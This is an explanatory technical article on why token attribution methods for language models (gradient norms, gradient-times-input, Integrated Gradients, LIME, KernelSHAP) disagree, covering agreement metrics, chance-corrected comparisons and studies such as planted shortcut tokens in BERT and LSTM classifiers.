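# Why token attributions for language models disagree: subwords, gradient aggregation, targets and long inputs

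## What is a token attribution, and when do two of them disagree?

A token attribution is a set of scores for one output of a language model. Each piece of the input text gets one score, which is meant to measure how much that piece contributed to the output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists some uses. Someone debugging a summary that contains an invented fact wants to know whether the fact came from the source document or from words the model had already written. A safety researcher wants to know which part of a prompt triggered a harmful answer. Dozens of methods compute such scores, and two of them will often rank different words highest for the same model and sentence.

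### From a sentence to a probability

A language model reads the sentence "The film was not dull" as a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a special symbol, such as one that marks the start of a text. Tokens that are only part of a word are called subwords. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software library for attribution, gives the example of "Explanation" split into "Expl" and "anation". For simplicity, we will treat each word of the film sentence as one token, so the model reads five tokens.

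*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens next in a decoder-only transformer, the GPT-like design that predicts a text one token at a time from left to right. The model looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector of $d$ numbers, the token's embedding, so five tokens give five vectors. These pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every vector in two steps. The attention step adds information from the same position and earlier ones, in proportions that the model computes for each text. The feedforward step then works on each position separately, so "film" can influence what the model computes at the position of "dull" only through attention.

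After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, the one that started out as the embedding of "dull", by a second table called the unembedding matrix. This gives one number for every entry in the vocabulary: its logit, a raw score for that entry as the next token. Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_w$ and dividing by the total:

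$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three entries, with "but" at a logit of 3, "and" at 2 and "because" at 0, their probabilities would be about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. An attribution traces one of these numbers, such as the logit of "but", back to the five input tokens.

### The main families of methods

Write $f$ for the number under explanation and $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$, written $\nabla_{x_i} f$, is a list of $d$ derivatives. Each one gives the rate at which $f$ would change if one of the numbers in the embedding moved by a tiny amount and everything else stayed put. In a table of loan applicants, a feature such as age is a single number and has a single derivative. A token has $d$ of them, and a gradient method therefore needs some rule for making one score out of many. A common rule takes the length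 of the vector, the gradient norm:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_p \qquad (p = 1 \text{ or } 2)$$

This score is never negative and measures how sensitive the output is to the token's embedding. With text, the derivative describes a change that no edit of the sentence could make, because the vocabulary has no word a tiny step away from "dull".

Gradient-times-input is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$, and it can be positive or negative. Ferrando and colleagues present it as a way to convert sensitivity into an estimate of importance. It relies on a first-order Taylor approximation, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also explains. If $f$ were linear in the embedding, the product would be the amount by which $f$ falls when the embedding shrinks to zero.

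Neural networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at an input can understate a feature's effect when the function has flattened out there, a problem called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ with a single input feature at $x = 1$. Moving that feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. Both the gradient and gradient-times-input would rate the feature as close to irrelevant, although it is the function's only input.

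Integrated Gradients deals with it by collecting gradients along a whole path. The analyst picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for missing information, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, this gives exactly 0.993. The scores of all tokens sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the gradients along the path, each multiplied by the distance travelled, add up to the total change in $f$. Software replaces the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps according to Sarpong and Commey, so completeness then holds only approximately. With a single step and an all-zero baseline, the method reduces to gradient-times-input.

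Text has no obvious baseline to represent missing information. Nguyen uses all-zero embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that an ordinary left-to-right model was never trained to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. That paper works with a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens, so it uses the embedding of the mask token, which marked empty positions throughout training. This is a good reason to prefer the mask for models trained with one, but left-to-right models have no equivalent.

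Perturbation methods alter the text and measure how the output changes, so they need no gradients. The simplest, occlusion, masks or replaces one token at a time and takes the drop in $f$ as that token's score. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the log-probability of a generated token as one output to measure. The scores also depend on how the analyst removes a token. Deleting "not" from "The film was not dull" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "dull" makes the model continue from the middle of a phrase.

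LIME and KernelSHAP remove tokens in combinations. LIME samples many partly masked versions of the input and records the output for each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which tokens are present, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. KernelSHAP does the same with one particular set of weights. For five tokens there are 32 possible masks. Those that keep or drop one token get a weight of 0.2, those that keep two or three get about 0.067, and the fit must reproduce the output exactly for the full and the empty input. If KernelSHAP uses all the masks, its coefficients equal the Shapley values. A token's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added.

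These methods give different scores even on a trivial function. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1 and neither feature has any effect without the other. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and Shapley values both give each feature ½. Gradient-times-input and occlusion both give each feature 1, in occlusion's case because setting either feature to zero makes the output 0. The scores differ in size, but the two features tie under every method. Moving the Integrated Gradients baseline to $(1, 0)$ breaks the tie, giving $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, although the method, function and input are unchanged. Both calculations are correct. With the new baseline, $x_1$ is already at 1, so the change in output comes entirely from $x_2$.

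### Measures of agreement

Whether a difference counts as a disagreement depends on what people want from the scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 said two explanations disagreed when their top features were different, 19 when the top features had different signs, 18 when the top features came in a different order, and 16 when certain features of interest were ranked in a different order relative to each other. All but one of the 25 thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared directly, so a difference in size alone did not count.

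Krishna and colleagues, who went on to measure disagreement on tables, news text and images, turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look only at the top of the list. Let $T_k(A)$ be the $k$ tokens with the highest scores under attribution $A$, going by magnitude and ignoring the sign, and let $r_A(i)$ be the rank of token $i$. Feature agreement, or top-k agreement, is the share of top tokens that two attributions have in common:

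$$\frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared token only if it also holds the same position in both lists:

$$\frac{|\{i \in T_k(A) \cap T_k(B) : r_A(i) = r_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement puts a different condition on the shared tokens, namely that both attributions give them the same sign:

$$\frac{|\{i \in T_k(A) \cap T_k(B) : \operatorname{sign}(A_i) = \operatorname{sign}(B_i)\}|}{k}$$

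Signed rank agreement, the strictest of the four, demands the same position and the same sign.

The remaining two measures compare the order of a whole set of features, which can be all of them. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both attributions put in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation works from the differences in rank. For $n$ tokens without ties it is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \big(r_A(i) - r_B(i)\big)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

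It equals 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal.

Now let two methods score the film sentence. The numbers are invented, and the ranks go by magnitude.

| Token | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| film | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| was | 0.2 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| not | 0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| dull | 0.7 | 2 | −0.8 | 1 |

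Both methods have "not" and "dull" as their top two tokens, so top-2 agreement is 1, the best possible value. But the two tokens swap places, so rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement is also 0, because A gives both tokens positive scores and B gives both negative ones. These two tokens each move by one rank and the other three don't move, so Spearman's coefficient is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. One could truthfully report that the two attributions agree perfectly, almost perfectly or not at all, depending on the metric.

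The figures also depend on details that are easy to leave out of a write-up. If tokens are ranked by signed score, from most positive to most negative, "not" and "dull" drop to the bottom of B's list and Spearman's coefficient falls from 0.9 to −0.5. Top-k agreement depends on both $k$ and the number of tokens $n$. Two random rankings share on average a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$ tokens, which is 0.4 here, and with $k = 5$ the agreement would be 1 for any two methods. A top-k figure therefore means little without the input length.

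Sign agreement can also mislead when one method cannot produce negative scores. All of A's scores are positive, as they would be if A were a gradient norm, which cannot mark a token as counting against the output. The zero would then result from how A is calculated, and A and B would not necessarily disagree about whether "dull" counts for or against the output. A zero is much more serious when both methods produce signed scores. One of the interviewed data scientists described two explanations of a refused loan, with bankruptcy counting towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. Only the first explanation gave the data scientist any reason to trust the model.

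Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of an absent feature. Otherwise, it reflects the analyst's choices. The $x_1 x_2$ example supports this view. Still, someone who asks which words mattered usually has no baseline in mind, so two different answers remain a problem for that person even when both are calculated correctly.

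With text, the analyst must also choose which unit receives a score, how to reduce a vector to a number, which target to use, and how to handle length.

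## Do attributions for language models disagree more than those for tables and images?

Krishna and colleagues used their six measures to compare attributions on tables, text and images. Agreement was lower for text than for tables, and they suggest that disagreement grows with the number of features. Part of the gap comes from the measures, because two methods agree by chance more often when there are few features. Images don't fit the pattern well, since attributions over pixels agreed no better than attributions over words.

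### Tables, news sentences and photographs

The six methods in the experiment were the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added.

Krishna and colleagues trained logistic regression, a small neural network and two tree-based models on each of two tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label for high or low risk of reoffending. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For text, they used AG News, which contains sentences from news articles on four topics. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, and it classified 91% of the texts correctly. For images, they explained the output of ResNet-18, a network that labels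 photographs, on 1,449 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset that includes outlines of the objects. LIME and KernelSHAP scored the outlined regions, called superpixels, while the gradient methods scored single pixels.

On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation on the neural network was negative for several defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for those defendants. Agreement was even lower on German Credit.

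For AG News, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words from each method, a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The plain gradient and gradient-times-input shared 61% of their top 11 words, one of the better results. Rank correlations over all words were about 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and about 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others. The gradient methods correlated more highly with one another.

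The highest and lowest agreement were both on images. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, a top-k agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85 over superpixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 over pixels, and the correlations for the other pairs of gradient methods were about as low.

### How much agreement comes from luck

As in the film example, random rankings of $n$ features have an average top-k agreement of $k/n$. Their average rank agreement is $1/n$ for any $k$, because a random ranking puts the right feature in any given position with probability $1/n$.

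| Data | Features ($n$) | $k$ | Top-k agreement by chance | Lowest possible top-k agreement | Rank agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| German Credit | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| AG News | about 44 | 11 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.02 |

COMPAS has only seven features, so any two top-5 lists share at least three, and top-5 agreement can't fall below 0.6. A score of 0.61, which counts as good on AG News, would be close to the minimum on COMPAS. The small number of features also inflates rank agreement. Two random orderings of the COMPAS features would match in 14% of positions on average, which is more than most pairs of real methods did on the AG News sentences.

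A simple correction puts the figures on a common scale, with 0 for random rankings and 1 for identical ones:

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

This correction reduces the 0.61 on AG News to $(0.61 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.48$. Two methods on COMPAS would need a raw top-5 agreement of 0.85 to reach the same corrected value.

The 0.48 is probably slightly too high, because sentences vary in length. With $k = 11$, chance agreement is 0.5 for a sentence of 22 words and 0.17 for one of 66. These average 0.33, but chance agreement for a sentence of the average length, 44 words, is only 0.25. Random rankings are also a weak baseline for text, because two methods that agree only that "the" and "of" matter little will beat chance without agreeing on which of the other words matter most.

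Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS because 20 features allow many more rankings than seven. The extra features would lower rank agreement even if the methods were equally good on both tables, because the agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 to 0.05. The same argument applies when comparing tables with text.

Rank agreement is also a strict measure for a list of 11 words. Suppose method B's list is the same as method A's, except that B adds a new word at the top and moves the others down one place. The two methods still share 10 of their 11 top words, but their rank agreement is 0. Values under 0.1 therefore show only that the lists differ at over 90% of positions, though Krishna and colleagues read them as disagreement on over 90% of the top features.

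### The gap that remains

Spearman's rank correlation averages 0 for random rankings of any length, so chance doesn't distort it in this way. By this measure, disagreement doesn't look clearly worse for text than for tables. The correlations on AG News mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 or higher, while many pairs of methods on COMPAS had negative correlations for some defendants.

The plain gradient and gradient-times-input agreed better on text than on tables, possibly because tables can contain zeros. If a table codes sex as 0 or 1, everyone with a 0 gets a gradient-times-input score of 0 for sex, however large the gradient is. This rarely happens with text because word embeddings are almost never all zeros.

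The best evidence that attributions disagree more for text comes from LIME and KernelSHAP. The two methods correlated at 0.90 on image regions, while KernelSHAP reached at most about 0.4 with any method on the news sentences. This gap is too large to be explained by chance. But the outlines in PASCAL VOC follow whole objects, so a photograph probably has only a handful of regions, although Krishna and colleagues give no count. With few regions, a small sample of masks covers most of the possible ones.

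KernelSHAP's scores are much harder to estimate for text because there are far more possible masks. KernelSHAP used all 128 masks for a COMPAS record, but only 500 of about 18 trillion for a 44-word sentence from AG News. Krishna and colleagues found that more samples made little difference to the scores. Still, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) shows that KernelSHAP can be very unstable on this dataset. The study explained each text ten times with identical settings. With 100 samples, the average distance between two runs was in the millions. With 300 it was still 0.95, which is large because the model's output was a probability, so the scores from one run should sum to at most 1. On three tabular datasets, 125 samples brought the distance down to between 0.13 and 0.21. A method that changes this much from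 run to run can't agree well with any other method, so some of the disagreement on text may be sampling noise.

The gradient methods show the opposite pattern. A rank correlation of 0.001 means that two methods' rankings of an image's pixels are almost unrelated, and none of the correlations that Krishna and colleagues quote for text is that low. At the usual ResNet-18 input size of 224 by 224, an image has 50,176 pixels, many of them in plain areas where one pixel matters about as much as the next. Whether attributions agree better for images than for text therefore depends on whether the methods score regions or pixels.

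Practitioners also see attributions disagree on data other than text. In a later survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 of 19 practitioners said they encountered disagreeing explanations in their daily work. Sixteen of the 19 used attribution methods on tables, and only six on text. The researchers also showed participants pairs of COMPAS explanations. For each pair of methods, they picked the defendant for whom the two methods had the highest rank correlation. Participants still said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers.

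### Transformers disagree more than LSTMs

Current language models are transformers, and an LSTM may be a poor guide to them. Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared the two designs on the same five datasets in *Order in the Court* (2021). They used a BiLSTM, which is an LSTM that processes text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer that they trained to classify texts. For two of the datasets, IMDb and SST-2, the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The other three contain pairs of sentences. For MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, and for Quora, it is to decide whether two questions are duplicates.

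Neely and colleagues trained three copies of each model and explained 500 test examples per dataset with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a baseline and passes the differences back to the input. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, which is the share of token pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Like Spearman's coefficient, it runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for random rankings. Excluding comparisons between each SHAP variant and its parent method, $\tau$ averaged 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. If there are no ties, two methods put an average of 71% of token pairs in the same order on the BiLSTM and 55% on DistilBERT, compared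 with 50% by chance.

The table gives $\tau$ for two pairs of methods. IG stands for Integrated Gradients.

| Dataset | LIME and IG, BiLSTM | LIME and IG, DistilBERT | IG and DeepLIFT, BiLSTM | IG and DeepLIFT, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| MNLI | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Quora | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

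Both models were given the same texts, so text alone can't explain the difference. Accuracy can't explain it either. On IMDb, the BiLSTM classified 87.2% of reviews correctly and DistilBERT 89.0%, but the correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.65 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Even Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, which are closely related, had a correlation on SST-2 of 0.97 on the BiLSTM and 0.50 on DistilBERT. The LSTM figures from Krishna and colleagues therefore probably understate how much attributions disagree on transformers.

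Interactions between words may be part of the reason. For a linear function with an all-zero baseline, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give identical scores. They can differ when the effect of one input depends on another, as in the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$. Neely and colleagues also trained versions of both models with equal attention weights in place of learned ones. On MNLI this barely affected the BiLSTM, but DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 59.9%, so it evidently relied much more on learned connections between words. IMDb fits this explanation less well, because DistilBERT lost only about one point of accuracy with equal weights and its attributions still disagreed. DistilBERT also splits some words into subwords, whereas the BiLSTM used word vectors, so the methods did not score exactly the same units in both models.

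None of this shows that language itself causes the disagreement. A transformer can also process a photograph cut into patches or a table with one token per column, and attributions might disagree just as much there.

### How much of the ranking to compare

Kendall's $\tau$ gives every pair of tokens the same weight, even when both tokens have little influence. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, includes an example from SST-2. Almost every method highlighted the word "technically" in a film review, and the coloured maps of the scores looked roughly alike, yet the average $\tau$ was 0.01. The methods agreed on the word that stood out but disagreed about the order of words with little influence. Someone who only wants the most important words could reasonably ignore most of that disagreement.

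Looking only at the top $k$ tokens avoids this, but requires choosing $k$. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) tested how much the choice matters in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. They trained DistilBERT on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label. The inputs average 21 tokens, of which people marked about four.

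Their measure, agreement@k, differs from the top-k agreement that Krishna and colleagues use. Each token gets a relevance score, the share of methods that have it in their top $k$, and agreement@k is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selected. Suppose two methods share a fraction $s$ of their top tokens. Then $sk$ tokens have a relevance of 1 and $2(1-s)k$ tokens have a relevance of ½, which gives

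$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{sk + (1-s)k}{sk + 2(1-s)k} = \frac{1}{2-s}$$

Two methods with no top tokens in common therefore still score 0.5. The 0.61 from AG News would be 0.72 on this measure, so the two papers' figures can't be compared without conversion.

LIME and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that masks groups of tokens, agreed best with each other, particularly for small $k$. Every pair that included gradient-times-input or Integrated Gradients was among those that agreed least. By contrast, Krishna and colleagues had found that on their LSTM the gradient methods agreed well with one another and KernelSHAP agreed poorly with every other method. Two methods that agree on one model may therefore disagree on another.

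Kamp and colleagues then use the scores to set $k$ for each input and method. Their rule selects every token that scores higher than both neighbours and above the sentence average. In the earlier film example, method A gave "The film was not dull" the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.44. The rule selects only "not", because "dull" is next to it and scores lower. Leaving out such neighbours can be useful when several adjacent tokens belong to one phrase, but here it would lose half of the phrase that matters, "not dull".

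With this rule, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input agreed better with the other methods. Summed over pairs of methods, the gain for gradient-times-input was 0.10 over a fixed $k$ of 1, 0.05 over 3 and 0.01 over 5, with no gain above 5. Part of this may again be chance, because longer lists overlap more, and the rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Two random lists of seven tokens from a 21-token input share a third of their tokens on average, while two random lists of one token match only about 5% of the time. Applying the same peak rule to random scores would show how much of the gain is real.

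### Models that generate text

DistilBERT only classifies text, but in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, that answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers. They used LIME and Integrated Gradients to test whether an explanation depends on the same words of the question as the answer does. For each question, they computed one attribution for the answer and one for each of five sampled explanations, then ranked the explanations by how closely their attributions matched the answer's.

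When LIME and Integrated Gradients were used to rank five explanations for each of 10,880 questions, the two rankings had the same explanation first about 20% of the time and shared about 60% of their top three. This is no better than chance, since two random rankings of five items would agree on the first item 20% of the time and share 60% of their top three on average. Admoni and colleagues nevertheless call it moderate agreement. The two methods might still agree on many individual tokens, because the rankings are of whole explanations. Noise could also be responsible for the low agreement, especially if the five explanations for a question were about equally good.

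The attribution method also changed how consistent the models appeared. For the larger model on one dataset, the average Spearman correlation between the attributions for answers and explanations was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. But cosine similarity, which compares the scores themselves instead of their order, was higher with LIME (0.08) than with Integrated Gradients (0.02).

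When Admoni and colleagues trained the models to write explanations that matched better according to one attribution method, the improvement mostly failed to carry over to other methods. They take this as a sign that the methods measure different kinds of importance. They reject the idea that the training exploited quirks of one method, because it used only Spearman correlation, yet cosine similarity also improved. This argument isn't strong, because both measures use scores from the same attribution method, so exploiting a quirk in LIME, for example, could raise both.

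Other recent work runs several methods on the same generative models but measures how well each method reflects the model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does this for six models, including GPT-2 and small versions of Llama and Qwen, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does it for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These scores can't replace a measure of agreement, because two methods can score equally well on average and still pick different tokens.

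### A fair comparison

Testing whether text itself makes attributions diverge would require training the same kind of model on all three types of data, for example a transformer that reads words, image patches or table columns. Each input would have the same number of units to score, and $k$ would be the same share of those units. The methods, baselines and kind of output explained would also stay the same. Sarpong and Commey similarly propose that investigating any disagreement should start with checking that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units. Within each group of methods, the image experiment by Krishna and colleagues compares scores for the same units, but the 0.90 is for regions and the 0.001 is for pixels.

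A comparison of disagreement across text, tables and images would need sampling-based methods to use enough samples that they give nearly the same scores when run twice. It would also need several trained models per dataset, because two equally accurate models can have quite different attributions.

Müller and colleagues meet many of these conditions. They trained 20 BiLSTMs on AG News and 100 small networks on each of three tables with 16 to 34 features, which describe dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals. The networks for each dataset differed only in their random starting weights. Müller and colleagues applied the same five methods to every network, leaving out only gradient-times-input from the six that Krishna and colleagues used. On every dataset, $k$ was about a quarter of the number of features, so chance agreement was between 0.24 and 0.27.

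For each model, Müller and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of methods by how much they agreed, then compared the rankings between models using Kendall's $\tau$. With top-k agreement, $\tau$ averaged 0.67 on the AG News texts and 0.65, 0.66 and 0.63 on the three tables. All four averages are probably too high, because the calculation left out correlations that were not statistically significant. But there is no sign that the pattern of disagreement is less stable for text, and if anything it varied less between models on AG News than on the tables.

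These correlations concern which pairs agree most, so they would stay the same even if every pair agreed much less on text. Average top-k agreement for each dataset, calculated from the same runs, would test the claim much better. But it would still compare a BiLSTM with simpler networks, and Neely and colleagues' results suggest that the type of network can matter a great deal.

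## How does reducing a gradient vector to one number change the ranking of tokens?

Two attributions computed from the same gradient can rank a sentence's tokens in opposite orders. In the standard version of BERT, a transformer mostly trained to classify text, each token's gradient has 768 entries, which the analyst has to reduce to one score. Depending on the reduction rule, the word that decides BERT's output can rank first or close to last.

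### Four rules and what they measure

Write $g$ for the gradient of the output with respect to one token's embedding $x$, both with $d$ entries. The common rules are the L1 norm, the L2 norm, the mean, and the dot product with the embedding:

$$\lVert g\rVert_1=\sum_k |g_k| \qquad \lVert g\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2} \qquad \bar g=\frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_k \qquad g\cdot x=\sum_k g_k x_k$$

The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient $g$ measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the embedding. If the embedding can move a tiny distance $r$ in any direction, the output can rise by at most about $r\lVert g\rVert_2$. If each entry can separately move up or down by $r$, the limit is about $r\lVert g\rVert_1$. The two norms can rank tokens differently. For example, a gradient of $(3, 0)$ has a larger L2 norm than $(2, 2)$ (3 against 2.83) but a smaller L1 norm (3 against 4). When gradients have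 hundreds of entries of broadly similar size, the L1 norm is close to a fixed multiple of the L2 norm, so the two rankings rarely differ much.

The dot product $g \cdot x$, also called the gradient-times-input score, is the rate at $s = 1$ at which the output changes when the embedding $x$ is multiplied by a factor $s$. The mean of the gradient's entries reflects how the output changes when every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, which is hard to connect to any question about a text.

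The norm and the dot product are related by

$$g\cdot x=\lVert g\rVert_2\,\lVert x\rVert_2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. A token can therefore move up the ranking because its embedding is long, or drop to a score of zero because its gradient is at a right angle to its embedding. The cosine also supplies the sign. The mean obeys the same formula, up to a constant, with a vector of ones in place of the embedding.

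Most of this doesn't arise with tabular data. With one number per feature, both norms equal the absolute value of the mean, and the angle can only be 0 or 180 degrees. The analyst still has to decide whether to multiply the gradient by the feature's value. That choice alone can matter a great deal, since the plain gradient and gradient-times-input disagreed strongly on the COMPAS dataset.

A pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. If gradients and inputs pointed in random directions, the standard deviation of $|\cos\theta|$ would be 58% of its average for pixels, 76% for tokens with 768 numbers, and zero for table columns, which have one number each. By this measure, a pixel is closer to a token than to a column. In real photographs, though, the three colour values tend to rise and fall together, which probably makes the choice of rule matter less.

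### Three tokens and three rankings

A small example with two-number embeddings shows how far the rules can diverge.

| Token | Gradient | Embedding | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Dot product | $\cos\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3) | (1, 1) | 6 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 0.5 | −4 | −0.8 |

Both norms rank the tokens A, C, B. The same three gradients give the order C, B, A when ranked by the magnitude of the dot product, and B, C, A when ranked by the mean. Spearman's coefficient is −0.5 between the norm and dot-product rankings, and −1 between the norm and mean rankings. Ranking the dot products from most positive to most negative instead gives B, A, C.

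Token A ranks first by the norm and last by the dot product because its gradient is at a right angle to its embedding. Moving the embedding from (1, 1) towards (2, 0) would raise the output quickly, but shrinking it towards (0, 0) would at first change nothing. The norm correctly reflects the output's sensitivity to A, and the dot product correctly reflects that scaling A down has no immediate effect.

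The mean is harder to defend because it depends on the sign used to store each embedding number, which is arbitrary. Suppose a programmer stores the second number of every embedding with the opposite sign and has the model flip it back before use. The model's outputs, the norms and the dot products all stay the same. But the gradients become (3, 3), (1, −1) and (2, 1), with means of 3, 0 and 1.5, so the ranking by mean reverses to A, C, B.

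### Inserted tokens as an answer key

The algebra above doesn't show which score best identifies the tokens that a real model relies on. To test this, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained models on texts in which they had planted the tokens that the scores should find. In their opening example, which uses one film review and one BERT model, the token "eastwood" had the highest score by L2 gradient norm, the lowest by gradient-times-input and LIME, and a middle score by Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the model had learned to associate certain names with good or bad reviews could not have told whether this example supported the suspicion.

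They used three datasets with two labels each. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, which average 20 tokens in SST-2 and about ten times as many in IMDb. The third, Toxicity, contains Wikipedia comments of varied length, 9% of them toxic. The researchers invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the data, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and labeled each copy according to the inserted tokens. These copies made each dataset 20% larger.

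The planted rule, or shortcut, took three forms:

- **Single token:** one of two invented tokens is present, and it determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a further invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so learning that one token was not enough for a model.

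They trained a BERT model and a bidirectional LSTM for each combination of dataset and shortcut, and checked that the models had learned the rule. These models were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing. Training on the shortcuts lowered average accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points. We can therefore be confident that the inserted tokens decided the output, which is rarely possible with natural text.

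Precision is the share of the shortcut tokens ranked in the top k, where k is the number of shortcut tokens (one or two). The table gives precision for the L2 norm, the signed mean and gradient-times-input (G×I) when each is used to explain the logit.

| Dataset and shortcut | BERT, norm | BERT, mean | BERT, G×I | LSTM, norm | LSTM, mean | LSTM, G×I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
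| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| IMDb, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| IMDb, token in context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| IMDb, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
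| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

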